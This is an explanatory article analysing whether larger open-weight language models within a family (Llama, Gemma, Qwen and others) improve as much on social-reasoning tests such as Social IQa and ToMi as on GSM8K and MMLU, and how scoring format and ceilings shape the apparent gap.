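# Does scaling up open-weight language models improve social reasoning as much as mathematics and knowledge?

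## What is being compared, and on which tests

Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text, and can then answer questions, hold conversations and solve problems. Developers often release them in several sizes, and the larger versions score higher on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. It is less clear whether they gain as much on tests of social reasoning, the ability to work out what other people believe, feel, want and will probably do. Open-weight models are best suited to answering this question because anyone can download them and give every size the same test.

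The question matters because developers and users want different things from a model. *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of a family of models, lists the latest update's gains in competition mathematics, logic puzzles, instruction following and coding. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open family, compares its models with rivals on knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following and cultural questions. Users, however, also bring models their problems with other people. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) pointed to voice assistants, tutoring systems, counselling support and software that helps groups hold discussions, all of which work badly if the software fails to track what each person knows or wants. Developers need do nothing special to improve social skill if it grows with model size, but if it lags, a high mathematics score is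 a poor guide to how well a model will advise someone about a quarrel.

### Models, sizes and families

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models by how much their developers release. Users can access a closed-weight model only through its developer's online interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does. Open-source developers also publish the training data and code. A model's size normally means its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has 7 billion.

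Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 and updated that December, is a convenient example. It comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B, and three main versions. The base model has learned only to predict text. The Instruct version has had instruction tuning, which is further training in answering questions and following requests. The Think version is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Comparing the 7B and 32B base models comes close to testing the effect of size alone. If the 7B Instruct model were compared with the 32B Think model, both size and later training would differ, so nobody could tell which one caused a difference in the results.

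Further training can raise a model's scores substantially without adding parameters. After the first release, Ai2 trained the 32B Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Its score rose by more than 5 points on a mathematics competition test and by more than 20 on a test of following instructions.

"Scaling" can mean adding parameters, training text, or compute, which is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. A common rule of thumb puts compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, a 32B model needs about four and a half times the compute of a 7B model to train on the same text, so parameters and compute usually rise together within a family. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so they have two parameter counts. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B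 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba released the weights of one such model in December 2026. By the usual naming convention, Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them on any one token.

Comparing models within a family removes some of these difficulties. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, defines a family as a set of models from one provider that typically share features such as pre-training method but differ in things like parameter count and instruction tuning. A developer may still give the larger model different data or more careful post-training, but two sizes of Olmo have far more in common than an Olmo and a Qwen.

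### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known test of it in 1983. In the version retold in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), a boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children taking the test must say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. A child who answers "green" has said where the chocolate is without taking Maxi's belief into account.

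Wimmer and Perner told children two stories of this kind. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Forgetting does not explain most of the failures, since children in the middle group who answered wrongly could still say where the object had been at the start about 80% of the time. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted the method for a study of autistic children. This version uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, and many people now know the test by their names.

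With only two cupboards, a child can pass this test without understanding what Maxi believes, just by noticing that he is bound to be wrong. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reported that when later experiments added a third hiding place, children did not pass reliably until the age of 6 or 7. Researchers who test language models mostly address this problem with a true-belief condition instead. They use almost the same story, but Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer becomes "green". A model that always names the first hiding place passes the false-belief story but fails this one.

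### Four tests and their scales

Social IQa is a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write its 37,588 questions, which ask about things like motives, feelings and likely next actions. In one question, Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, at arm wrestling, and the test taker is asked how Alex would feel. The right answer is that Alex feels boastful. The wrong answers, that Alex feels ashamed or needs more practice, would suit Aubrey. Many of the test's wrong answers are tempting in a similar way because the researchers collected them as correct answers to a different question about the same situation. Random guessing scores 33.3%. People scored 86.9% on a sample of the development questions and 84.4% on a sample of the final test questions. Some of the answers marked correct are disputable, which may explain part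 of the shortfall.

ToMi consists of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. Its questions ask about facts, such as where an object really is, first-order beliefs, such as where Nathan will look for it, and second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about somebody else's belief. In one second-order item, Ella and Oliver are in the laundry, and a pair of slippers is in a box. Ella leaves, and Oliver moves the slippers to a basket. The question is where Ella thinks Oliver will look for them. The answer is the box, because she doesn't know he moved them. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* put such questions to children aged 5 to 10. Every ToMi question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on average.

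GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics word problems. An invented example in its style is "Mina buys 4 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" The model has to produce the number, 33, without answer options, so a guess is almost never right.

MMLU covers 57 academic subjects with four-option questions, so random guessing scores 25% on average. An invented example would ask which organ produces insulin and offer the liver, the pancreas, the kidney and the spleen.

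| Test | Form of answer | Score from guessing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | one of three options | 33.3% | 86.9% (development set), 84.4% (test set) |
| ToMi | one of two places | 50% | no standard figure; adults get 83% on similar false-belief questions |
| GSM8K | a number | about 0% | no standard figure |
| MMLU | one of four options | 25% | experts: by estimate, near 86% |

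The adult figure for false-belief questions comes from a separate set of stories that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) provides the MMLU estimate, describing OpenAI's GPT-4 score of 86.4% in 2023 as close to the level of human experts.

These differences in scale make raw percentages misleading. A model that scores 55% on Social IQa has gained 21.7 of the 53.6 points between guessing and the human score, or about 40%, while a model that scores 55% on GSM8K is more than halfway to a perfect score. Ten extra points are nearly a fifth of the usable range on Social IQa but only a tenth on GSM8K. Comparing the raw point gains from small to large models across tests will therefore tend to understate the social gain.

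### How the question arose

In 2022 Sap and colleagues set out to challenge many researchers' expectation that larger models would acquire most abilities without special effort. They tested three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model family at the time, on Social IQa and ToMi, with up to 35 worked examples in the prompt. The smaller models did not pass 55% on ToMi's questions about beliefs. The largest model peaked at 60% on those questions and reached only 55% on Social IQa. It answered 90% to 100% of ToMi's factual questions correctly, so it could follow the stories, but it often mixed up the people involved. Told that Aubrey had babysat for Tracy, it predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a holiday, which is what Aubrey might do with the money.

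The researchers concluded that scale alone was probably not the best route to socially capable systems. Their evidence for small gains within one model family is sound but limited. They also cite a 73% score on Social IQa by PaLM, a Google model larger than GPT-3, which suggests that scale may help more. But the two models differed in much besides size, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

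In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023; journal version 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks and gave them to 11 models. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief versions and reversed copies of all four. Each of these eight stories had two prompts, and a model earned credit for the task only if it got all 16 right. Choosing at random between two words for each prompt would earn credit about once in 65,000 attempts.

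Models of up to 6.7 billion parameters solved no tasks. GPT-3 versions with about 175 billion parameters solved up to 20%, and ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of 6-year-old children. Including the true-belief stories lowered one GPT-3 version's score from 60% of the tasks to 20%.

Training must explain at least part of the rise in scores, although readers often took these results as proof that theory of mind grows with model size. The smallest models did fail, but the 175-billion-parameter version from January 2022 solved 5% of the tasks, while the November 2022 version, which was the same size, solved 20%. The size of ChatGPT-4 is unknown, and the study's design gives no way to measure how much of the rise came from training.

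The interpretation was just as contentious. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski left readers to conclude either that theory of mind had emerged in the models or that the classic tests do not measure it. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied that researchers should first rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with more parameters and more training data tend to score higher on theory-of-mind tests, though mostly still below people. More recent work on open-weight families, including that of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, also finds that size helps, but unevenly.

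Neither of the two founding studies compared the models' social reasoning scores with their mathematics scores, so they could show how much social reasoning improved, but not whether it improved less than other abilities.

### GSM8K and MMLU in 2026

Since then, the mathematics and knowledge tests have become easy for the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that leading systems now match or exceed human performance on MMLU, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* treats the 91.8% scored by OpenAI's o1 as the test's effective ceiling. The best available figure for GSM8K comes from a trade publication, AI Accelerator Institute's *The benchmark gap explained*, which gives 99% for GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026.

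That score also gives reason to doubt Stanford HAI's claim that 42% of GSM8K questions are invalid. The chart behind the claim shows "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty on inspection. On that reading, the 42% would be about 21 questions, a small fraction of a test with more than a thousand.

Researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 tests. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models in units of the gap's standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. On 29 of the tests the index was 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The paper deliberately widens the error margins by replacing the number of questions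 in each test with its square root, so an ordinary calculation would find fewer saturated tests.

A saturated test can still separate a small model from a large one, since the index covers only the top five models. Open base models also have room to improve on GSM8K, where several compared in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) score between 80% and 87%. The problem arises with the larger and more heavily trained members of a family. If a small model already scores 92%, its larger sibling can add at most 8 points, however much better it is at mathematics. On Social IQa, a small model at 60% can gain about 25 points before it reaches the human score. This ceiling can make mathematics appear to gain less from size than social reasoning does, and only harder mathematics tests or smaller models can reveal the true difference.

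## Small and large models in developers' own score tables

Developers' technical reports on model families give scores for base models, which mostly avoid this ceiling, usually with a separate entry for each size. Some also include Social IQa, which allows a direct comparison.

The scores in the table below come from three reports. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of Meta's Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers three sizes of Llama 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. All fourteen models in the table are base models, and all scores are percentages.

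| Family | Size | Social IQa | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B | 48.3 | 14.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 50.3 | 28.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2 | 34B | 50.9 | 42.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 50.7 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 49.5 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 52.2 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 | 405B | 53.7 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 51.8 | 25.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 53.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
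| Gemma 2 | 27B | 53.8 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 48.9 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 51.9 | 38.4 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 53.4 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 54.9 | 82.6 | 78.6 |

Meta held back the 34B version of Llama 2 because it lacked time to test the model's safety sufficiently. The Gemma 3 report has no GSM8K or MMLU scores for the 1B base model.

Scores in the Social IQa column span only 6.6 points, although the largest model has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. The range is about 40 points on MMLU and 74 on GSM8K. Llama 3 405B has about 50 times the parameters of Llama 3 8B and scores 31.8 points higher in mathematics and 18.5 higher in knowledge, but only 4.2 higher on Social IQa.

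### How certain the social gains are

Some of these social gains are small enough to be partly luck. The Llama 3 report gives each score a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score and N the number of questions. For Social IQa the margin is 2.2 points, which implies a test of about 2,000 questions. If two models' errors are independent, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 3.1 points.

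The 4.2-point gain from Llama 3 8B to 405B is larger than that. The gains for Llama 2 (2.4 points from 7B to 70B) and Gemma 2 (2.0 points from 2B to 27B) are smaller, and Gemma 3's gain of 3.0 points from 4B to 27B is borderline. A question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise, since both models answer the same questions. The largest model beats the smallest in all four families, so size very likely helps a little. But even if Llama 2's true gain were at the top of its range, about 5.5 points, it would be less than a quarter of the gain on MMLU.

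Leaked test questions don't explain much either. Meta's researchers flagged 63% of Social IQa questions for sharing eight-token sequences with Llama 3's training text. They estimated that this overlap raised the scores of the 8B, 70B and 405B models by 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 points. It would therefore account for only 0.6 of the 4.2 points gained between the smallest and largest models. On GSM8K, it would account for 1.3 of the 31.8 points gained. The method flagged so much of MMLU that the researchers could not estimate the effect there.

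### Four measures of gain

Raw points can still mislead, because a point represents a larger improvement in some parts of a scale than in others. The Gemma 3 base models improve from 53.4% at 12B to 54.9% at 27B on Social IQa. The instruction-tuned models of the same sizes improve from 94.4% to 95.9% on GSM8K. Both gains are 1.5 points, but the mathematics gain eliminates more than a quarter of the smaller model's errors and the social gain only about 3%.

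Guessing inflates low scores the most. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. If c is the score from pure guessing and m is the highest achievable score, the model's score s will be c + k(m − c). The chance-corrected score is therefore k = (s − c)/(m − c). This is approximate, since a model may favor a tempting wrong answer instead of guessing evenly, but it makes scores on a three-option test and an open-ended one comparable.

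With s₁ and k₁ for the smaller model, s₂ and k₂ for the larger, and N₁ and N₂ for their parameter counts, there are four ways to express a gain:

- Points gained: s₂ − s₁.
- Gain in chance-corrected score: k₂ − k₁, which equals (s₂ − s₁)/(m − c).
- Share of remaining error removed: (s₂ − s₁)/(m − s₁).
- Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters: [ln(k₂/(1 − k₂)) − ln(k₁/(1 − k₁))] / log₁₀(N₂/N₁).

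The log-odds of a chance-corrected score k are the logarithm of k/(1 − k), the ratio of questions a model can answer without guessing to those it can't. The logarithm stretches out both ends of the scale. An increase of 1 takes a score from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. Dividing the increase by the logarithm of the size ratio allows a comparison between a model family whose sizes span a factor of seven and one whose sizes span a factor of fifty.

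Llama 2 is the best family for a worked example. Meta trained every size on the same 2 trillion tokens, and the 70B model is ten times the size of the 7B, so the divisor in the log-odds measure is 1. On Social IQa, c is 33.3% and m is provisionally 100%. The 7B model's 48.3% becomes a chance-corrected score of 22.5%, and the 70B model's 50.7% becomes 26.1%, a gain of 3.6 points. The 7B model had 51.7 points of error left and the larger model removed 2.4 of them, or 4.6%. The log-odds rise from −1.24 to −1.04. The same steps for the other two tests give these results:

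| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Social IQa | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 2.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 |
| Gain in chance-corrected score, in points | 3.6 | 42.2 | 31.5 |
| Share of remaining error removed | 4.6% | 49.4% | 43.1% |
| Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters | 0.20 | 2.04 | 1.34 |

Mathematics gains most and social reasoning least on all four measures. The corrections narrow the gap, but the mathematics gain is still about 10 times the social gain in log-odds, compared with almost 18 times in raw points.

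When the gains are closer together, their ranking can depend on the measure. From Llama 3 70B to 405B, knowledge (MMLU) improves more than mathematics (GSM8K) in points, 5.9 against 5.3, but less in the share of remaining error removed, 29% against 33%. Social IQa improves least on both measures, by 1.5 points and 3%.

### If the highest possible Social IQa score is below 100%

A ceiling of 100% is probably too high, but using the human score of 86.9% instead makes little difference to the Llama 2 results. The chance-corrected gain rises from 3.6 to 4.5 points, the share of error removed from 4.6% to 6.2%, and the change in log-odds from 0.20 to 0.21.

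The Llama 3 report suggests that the ceiling is much lower. It calls the commonsense tests, including Social IQa, "likely saturated" because Llama 3 70B beat Llama 2 70B by a wide margin on most other tests but not on these. On Social IQa, Llama 3 70B scored 52.2% and Llama 2 70B scored 50.7%. These scores are near a ceiling only if faulty questions or the scoring method make anything much above 55% unreachable. The next section examines the evidence for a lower ceiling.

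For Llama 2's social gain to match its MMLU gain, the ceiling would have to be as low as about 54% on the error measure and 52% on the log-odds measure. No ceiling would be low enough on the chance-corrected measure. Gemma 3 27B scored 54.9%, but the margin of error is too wide to completely rule out a ceiling of 54%.

The table below gives the change in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters for all four families, with three ceilings for Social IQa. The Gemma calculations use the exact parameter counts in Google's reports, excluding the part of Gemma 3 that processes images.

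| Family and sizes | GSM8K | MMLU | Social IQa, ceiling 100% | Social IQa, ceiling 86.9% | Social IQa, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 2.04 | 1.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 405B | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Social IQa comes last in every family, even with a ceiling of 60%. This comparison favors Social IQa, because GSM8K and MMLU keep a ceiling of 100% even though they probably contain some faulty questions too. The gap is no longer enormous at 60%, however, since the social gains of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are more than half their MMLU gains. With a ceiling of about 55%, Gemma 3's social gain would rank first, because the 27B model would almost have reached the ceiling. The ranking therefore holds unless the ceiling is in the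 mid-50s, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the ceiling, which these reports do not provide.

Llama 3's lower figures for mathematics and knowledge partly reflect diminishing returns. Its GSM8K log-odds rise by 1.43 per tenfold increase in parameters from 8B to 70B, but by only 0.60 from 70B to 405B. Between the same sizes, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58 for MMLU and from 0.22 to 0.14 for Social IQa.

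### A test that barely responds to anything

Newer Llama models, like larger ones, show little or no improvement on Social IQa. Touvron and colleagues also list scores for the first Llama models, so we can compare models of similar size but different training. Meta trained Llama 1 7B on 1 trillion tokens and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion, with better-cleaned data. Between these two models, MMLU rose by 10.2 points and GSM8K by 3.6, while Social IQa fell by 0.6. Between the largest models of each generation, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, MMLU rose by 5.5 points and GSM8K by 5.9, while Social IQa fell by 1.6. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, GSM8K rose by 26.9 points and Social IQa by 1.5.

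The extra training may have taught the models a great deal of mathematics and almost nothing about people, or Social IQa, as these developers score it, may be poor at detecting improvement. OpenBookQA, another test in the same reports, gives some support to the second explanation. Its multiple-choice questions are about elementary science rather than social life, yet its scores are just as flat, rising from 58.6% to 60.2% between Llama 2 7B and 70B, and from 45.0% to 49.2% between Llama 3 8B and 405B.

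Part of the gain in mathematics may come from the test conditions, if larger models learn more from worked examples or benefit more from writing out their working. Touvron and colleagues gave the models eight worked examples for GSM8K and five for MMLU, but none for Social IQa or OpenBookQA. The Gemma 3 report uses the same numbers for the three main tests. Its models also wrote out their working on GSM8K, while on Social IQa their answer was the option they gave the highest probability, adjusted for its length in characters.

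The lack of worked examples can't fully explain the flat scores on Social IQa and OpenBookQA. Llama 2 was also given none on the ARC Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, where its score rose from 45.9% to 57.4% between 7B and 70B. Something more specific to Social IQa and OpenBookQA must keep their scores flat.

### When small models learn from large ones

The Gemma families have a different problem. According to the *Gemma 2* (2024) report, Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next in a text, whereas distillation uses the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token. After "She slammed the door because she was", ordinary training might supply only the word "angry", while a teacher might give 60% to "angry", 20% to "upset"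 and smaller shares to other words. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's by adjusting the student's parameters to minimise −Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x), where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x.

Distillation helps small models a lot. Google trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one without a teacher and one with a 7B teacher. The first averaged 60.3% on three unnamed tests, and the second averaged 67.7%. Google used a teacher for the two smaller Gemma 2 models but not for the 27B, so the gap between the 27B and the smaller models is narrower than it would be if all three had been trained the same way.

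If distillation raises social scores more than the others, it would narrow the gap between small and large models on Social IQa in particular. The first generation of Gemma, which Google trained without distillation, allows a rough check. From the first 2B Gemma to the second, Social IQa rose by 2.2 points, GSM8K by 9.2 and MMLU by 9.9, even though the newer model was trained on less text. The Social IQa gain is slightly larger than the whole difference between the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Distillation, along with the other changes between generations, may well have hidden half of the effect of size on the social score.

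From the first 2B Gemma to the 27B Gemma 2, Social IQa rises by 4.0 points, MMLU by 32.9 and GSM8K by 58.9. This comparison mixes two generations, but the order is the same within the original Gemma family, where the gains from the 2B to the 7B model are 2.1, 22.1 and 36.7 points.

Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, so distillation didn't favor the small models. But it trained the larger ones on more text, with 4 trillion tokens for the 4B model and 14 trillion for the 27B. By the usual rule of thumb, the 27B model took about 24 times as much compute to train, although it has only about seven times as many parameters. Measuring gains per tenfold increase in compute instead of parameters would reduce Gemma 3's log-odds figures by about two-fifths on all three tests. This would affect comparisons with other families but not the ranking of the tests within Gemma 3.

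### Higher social scores in other reports

Other developers report much higher Social IQa scores. LLM Reference's *SocialIQA*, a web page that collects results from model cards and technical reports, lists IBM's Granite 3 base models at 59.8% for the 2B and 67.8% for the 8B. The 2B scores 6 points higher than Llama 3 405B. The page also lists Chameleon, a Meta family of text-and-image models, at 57.0% for the 7B and 63.3% for the 34B.

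The gains from size are also larger in these families. With a ceiling of 100%, log-odds rise by about 0.8 per tenfold increase in parameters for Granite and about 0.6 for Chameleon, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for the four families above. Granite's social gain is slightly larger than Llama 3's gain on MMLU, though the comparison is loose because the developers and settings differ. A third Granite model, with 1B parameters, scores 35.8%, barely above guessing. It uses only about 400 million of its parameters on any one token, so it isn't simply a smaller version of the other two.

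The highest score on the page is 80.1% on Social IQa with no worked examples, which LLM Reference quotes from the model card for the base model of Tencent's Hy4 flash. Four other models in the same row of the card score between 72.5% and 82.7%. Tencent released the weights, including the base model, in November 2026, two days after launching Hy4 flash in its own apps and cloud service, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

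Size can't explain why Hy4 flash scores 26 points more than Llama 3 405B, because Hy4 flash is the smaller model. It has about 220 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion on each token, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源*, 2026). Better training could account for some of the difference. But scores on this test had hardly changed over several generations of Llama, so a jump from the low 50s to about 80% suggests that Tencent scored the answers differently. We can't tell from the model card whether size matters under Tencent's test conditions, because all three versions it released are the same size. Tencent says it is preparing to release other Hy4 models.

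Reports disagree about mathematics as well. Meta's report gives Llama 3 8B 57.2% on GSM8K, but the *Gemma 2* report, drawing on public sources, gives it 45.7%. MMLU scores can also vary with the prompt and scoring method. When Google tried 12 combinations of the two, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for Gemma 2 2B, 1.0 for Gemma 2 27B and 6.9 for Mistral 7B. Comparing sizes within one report avoids most of these inconsistencies, but it doesn't help if the shared setting hides improvement on only one of the tests being compared.

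Newer reports may not settle the matter, because some have dropped the social test. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models but gives no Social IQa scores, no base-model results, and no other evidence of whether the larger models are better at understanding people. Its main table shows instruction-tuned models that reason at length before answering. Between the smallest and largest, scores rise from 60.0% to 85.2% on a harder version of MMLU and from 37.5% to 89.2% on a 2026 mathematics competition.

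Even if Social IQa were scored perfectly, it would cover only part of social reasoning. Many of its questions need only general knowledge of how people behave, and few require the reader to keep track of what one character knows and another doesn't. The larger models in a family could be much better at keeping track of this than the smaller ones without scoring higher in any table here.

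## How answer format and faulty labels affect Social IQa scores

Researchers score multiple-choice questions in two main ways, and switching between them can change a model's Social IQa score by more than 20 points. In completion format, the prompt contains the story and the question but not the answer options, and researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as the next piece of text. In multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the lettered options, and the model picks a letter. Developers' tables generally use completion format for Social IQa and multiple-choice format for MMLU, so the two scores differ in scoring method as well as subject.

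### One question in both formats

The arm-wrestling question asks how the winner, Alex, would feel. The options are "they need to practice more", "ashamed" and the correct answer, "boastful".

In completion format, the prompt ends with "Answer:". Researchers attach each option in turn and add up the log probabilities the model gives its tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the total by the option's length in characters or tokens. Another correction, pointwise mutual information, subtracts the total that the option would get after "Answer:" alone. This helps options that are improbable in any context, such as those containing rare words.

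The choice of correction can determine which option is selected, as these invented numbers show. The character counts include the space before each option, and the option with the highest number in a column is selected.

| Option | Characters | Total log-probability | Total per character | Total after "Answer:" alone | Total minus "Answer:" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| they need to practice more | 27 | −18.9 | −0.70 | −20.9 | 2.0 |
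| ashamed | 8 | −8.0 | −1.00 | −11.0 | 3.0 |
| boastful | 9 | −9.9 | −1.10 | −14.4 | 4.5 |

Choosing by the uncorrected total gives "ashamed", choosing by the total per character gives "they need to practice more", and only the last column gives "boastful". *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the methods on 15 base models. Over the whole test, dividing by characters gave the highest Social IQa score for 13 of them. Its average score was 57.4%, against 53.0% with the mutual-information correction and 51.5% with no correction.

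No correction fully solves the problem with a word like "boastful". A model may give "proud" a high probability as Alex's feeling, but "proud" isn't an option, and the model can't compare the options to find the closest match. In multiple-choice format it can, because the prompt lists all three as A, B and C before "Answer:". Researchers then compare only the probabilities of the three letters, so the length and rarity of the options matter much less.

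Answering with a letter adds a task, because the model must connect its chosen answer to the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the whole list, but could identify its letter only near the point where the model had to answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, a probe at the end of the list could still find the winner's position but not its letter. The models apparently choose an answer first and look up the letter afterwards. Both models can do this lookup, but a model that can't would score near chance even if it had chosen correctly.

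### Why small base models often fail with letters

Eight of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested scored between 32.8% and 35.1% on Social IQa in multiple-choice format, about what guessing would give. The same eight scored between 46.4% and 60.1% in completion format, so they had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't express it by choosing a letter.

Size is only part of the reason, and training matters at least as much. Falcon 7B was one of the eight, while StableLM2, with only 1.6 billion parameters, scored 64.3% with letters. Gu and colleagues found that one 7B OLMo model's multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The score then rose well above the completion score, which levelled off. Lettered lists are rare in ordinary text, so a base model may need a lot of training, or the right kind of text, before it can use them.

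This is a practical problem for developers, who often try out ideas on small models. Ai2 found that small trial models could score at chance on some tests, so it developed substitute measures while building Olmo 3.

### How much of the flat curve disappears

The table below gives the scores from *OLMES* for four model families. Every model's prompt included the same five worked examples before each question. The Social IQa scores come from 1,000 of the 1,954 development questions.

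| Model | Social IQa, completion | Social IQa, multiple choice | MMLU, completion | MMLU, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 51.7 | 33.5 | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| OLMo 1B | 51.5 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 26.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.5 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6 | 65.9 | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 51.1 | 66.6 |
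| Llama 3 70B | 65.6 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 79.8 |

In completion format, Llama 3 gains 3.0 points on Social IQa from 8B to 70B, close to the 2.7 points in Meta's own table. In multiple-choice format, where the prompt lists the answer options, the gain is 8.7 points. Completion format therefore misses about two-thirds of the improvement. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on these differences is about 4 points, so only the multiple-choice gain is clearly more than chance.

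Completion format also shrinks the gain from scaling on MMLU, but less than on Social IQa. Llama 3 gains 9.6 points on MMLU in completion format and 13.2 in multiple-choice format. The MMLU gain is about three times the Social IQa gain in completion format, but only one and a half times in multiple-choice format, where the models see the options. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a larger format effect on MMLU among smaller Llama models given no worked examples. From 1B to 8B, the score rose from 34.1% to 41.4% in completion format and from 42.3% to 64.7% in multiple-choice format.

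*OLMES* also has multiple-choice scores for two sizes of Gemma 2 and Qwen2. In the next table, the log-odds columns give the total change between the two sizes, after correction for guessing and with a ceiling of 100%. Both tests use the same pair of models, so the changes don't need to be divided by the difference in size.

| Family and sizes | Social IQa points, developer's table | Social IQa points, options shown | MMLU points, options shown | Social IQa log-odds, options shown | MMLU log-odds, options shown |
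|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | 2.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 2.7 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 1.5 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2, 0.5B to 7B | – | 23.3 | 26.5 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

The social gain is between 72% and 97% of the MMLU gain in log-odds. In the developers' tables, it is between 11% and 29% for the same Llama and Gemma models. Most of the apparent gap between social reasoning and knowledge on these tests therefore came from how the developers scored them. The same explanation fits OpenBookQA, the science test with equally flat scores in the developers' tables. When the options are visible, Llama 3's score on it rises from 77.2% at 8B to 93.4% at 70B.

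Some of these gains may reflect skill with lettered options rather than better social judgement. The newer of two OLMo 7B versions scores 76.1% on Social IQa in multiple-choice format, 41 points higher than the older version, but scores 1.6 points lower than the older version in completion format. The newer version evidently learned to answer multiple-choice questions, perhaps from similar questions in its training text, without assigning higher probability to the right answers as plain text.

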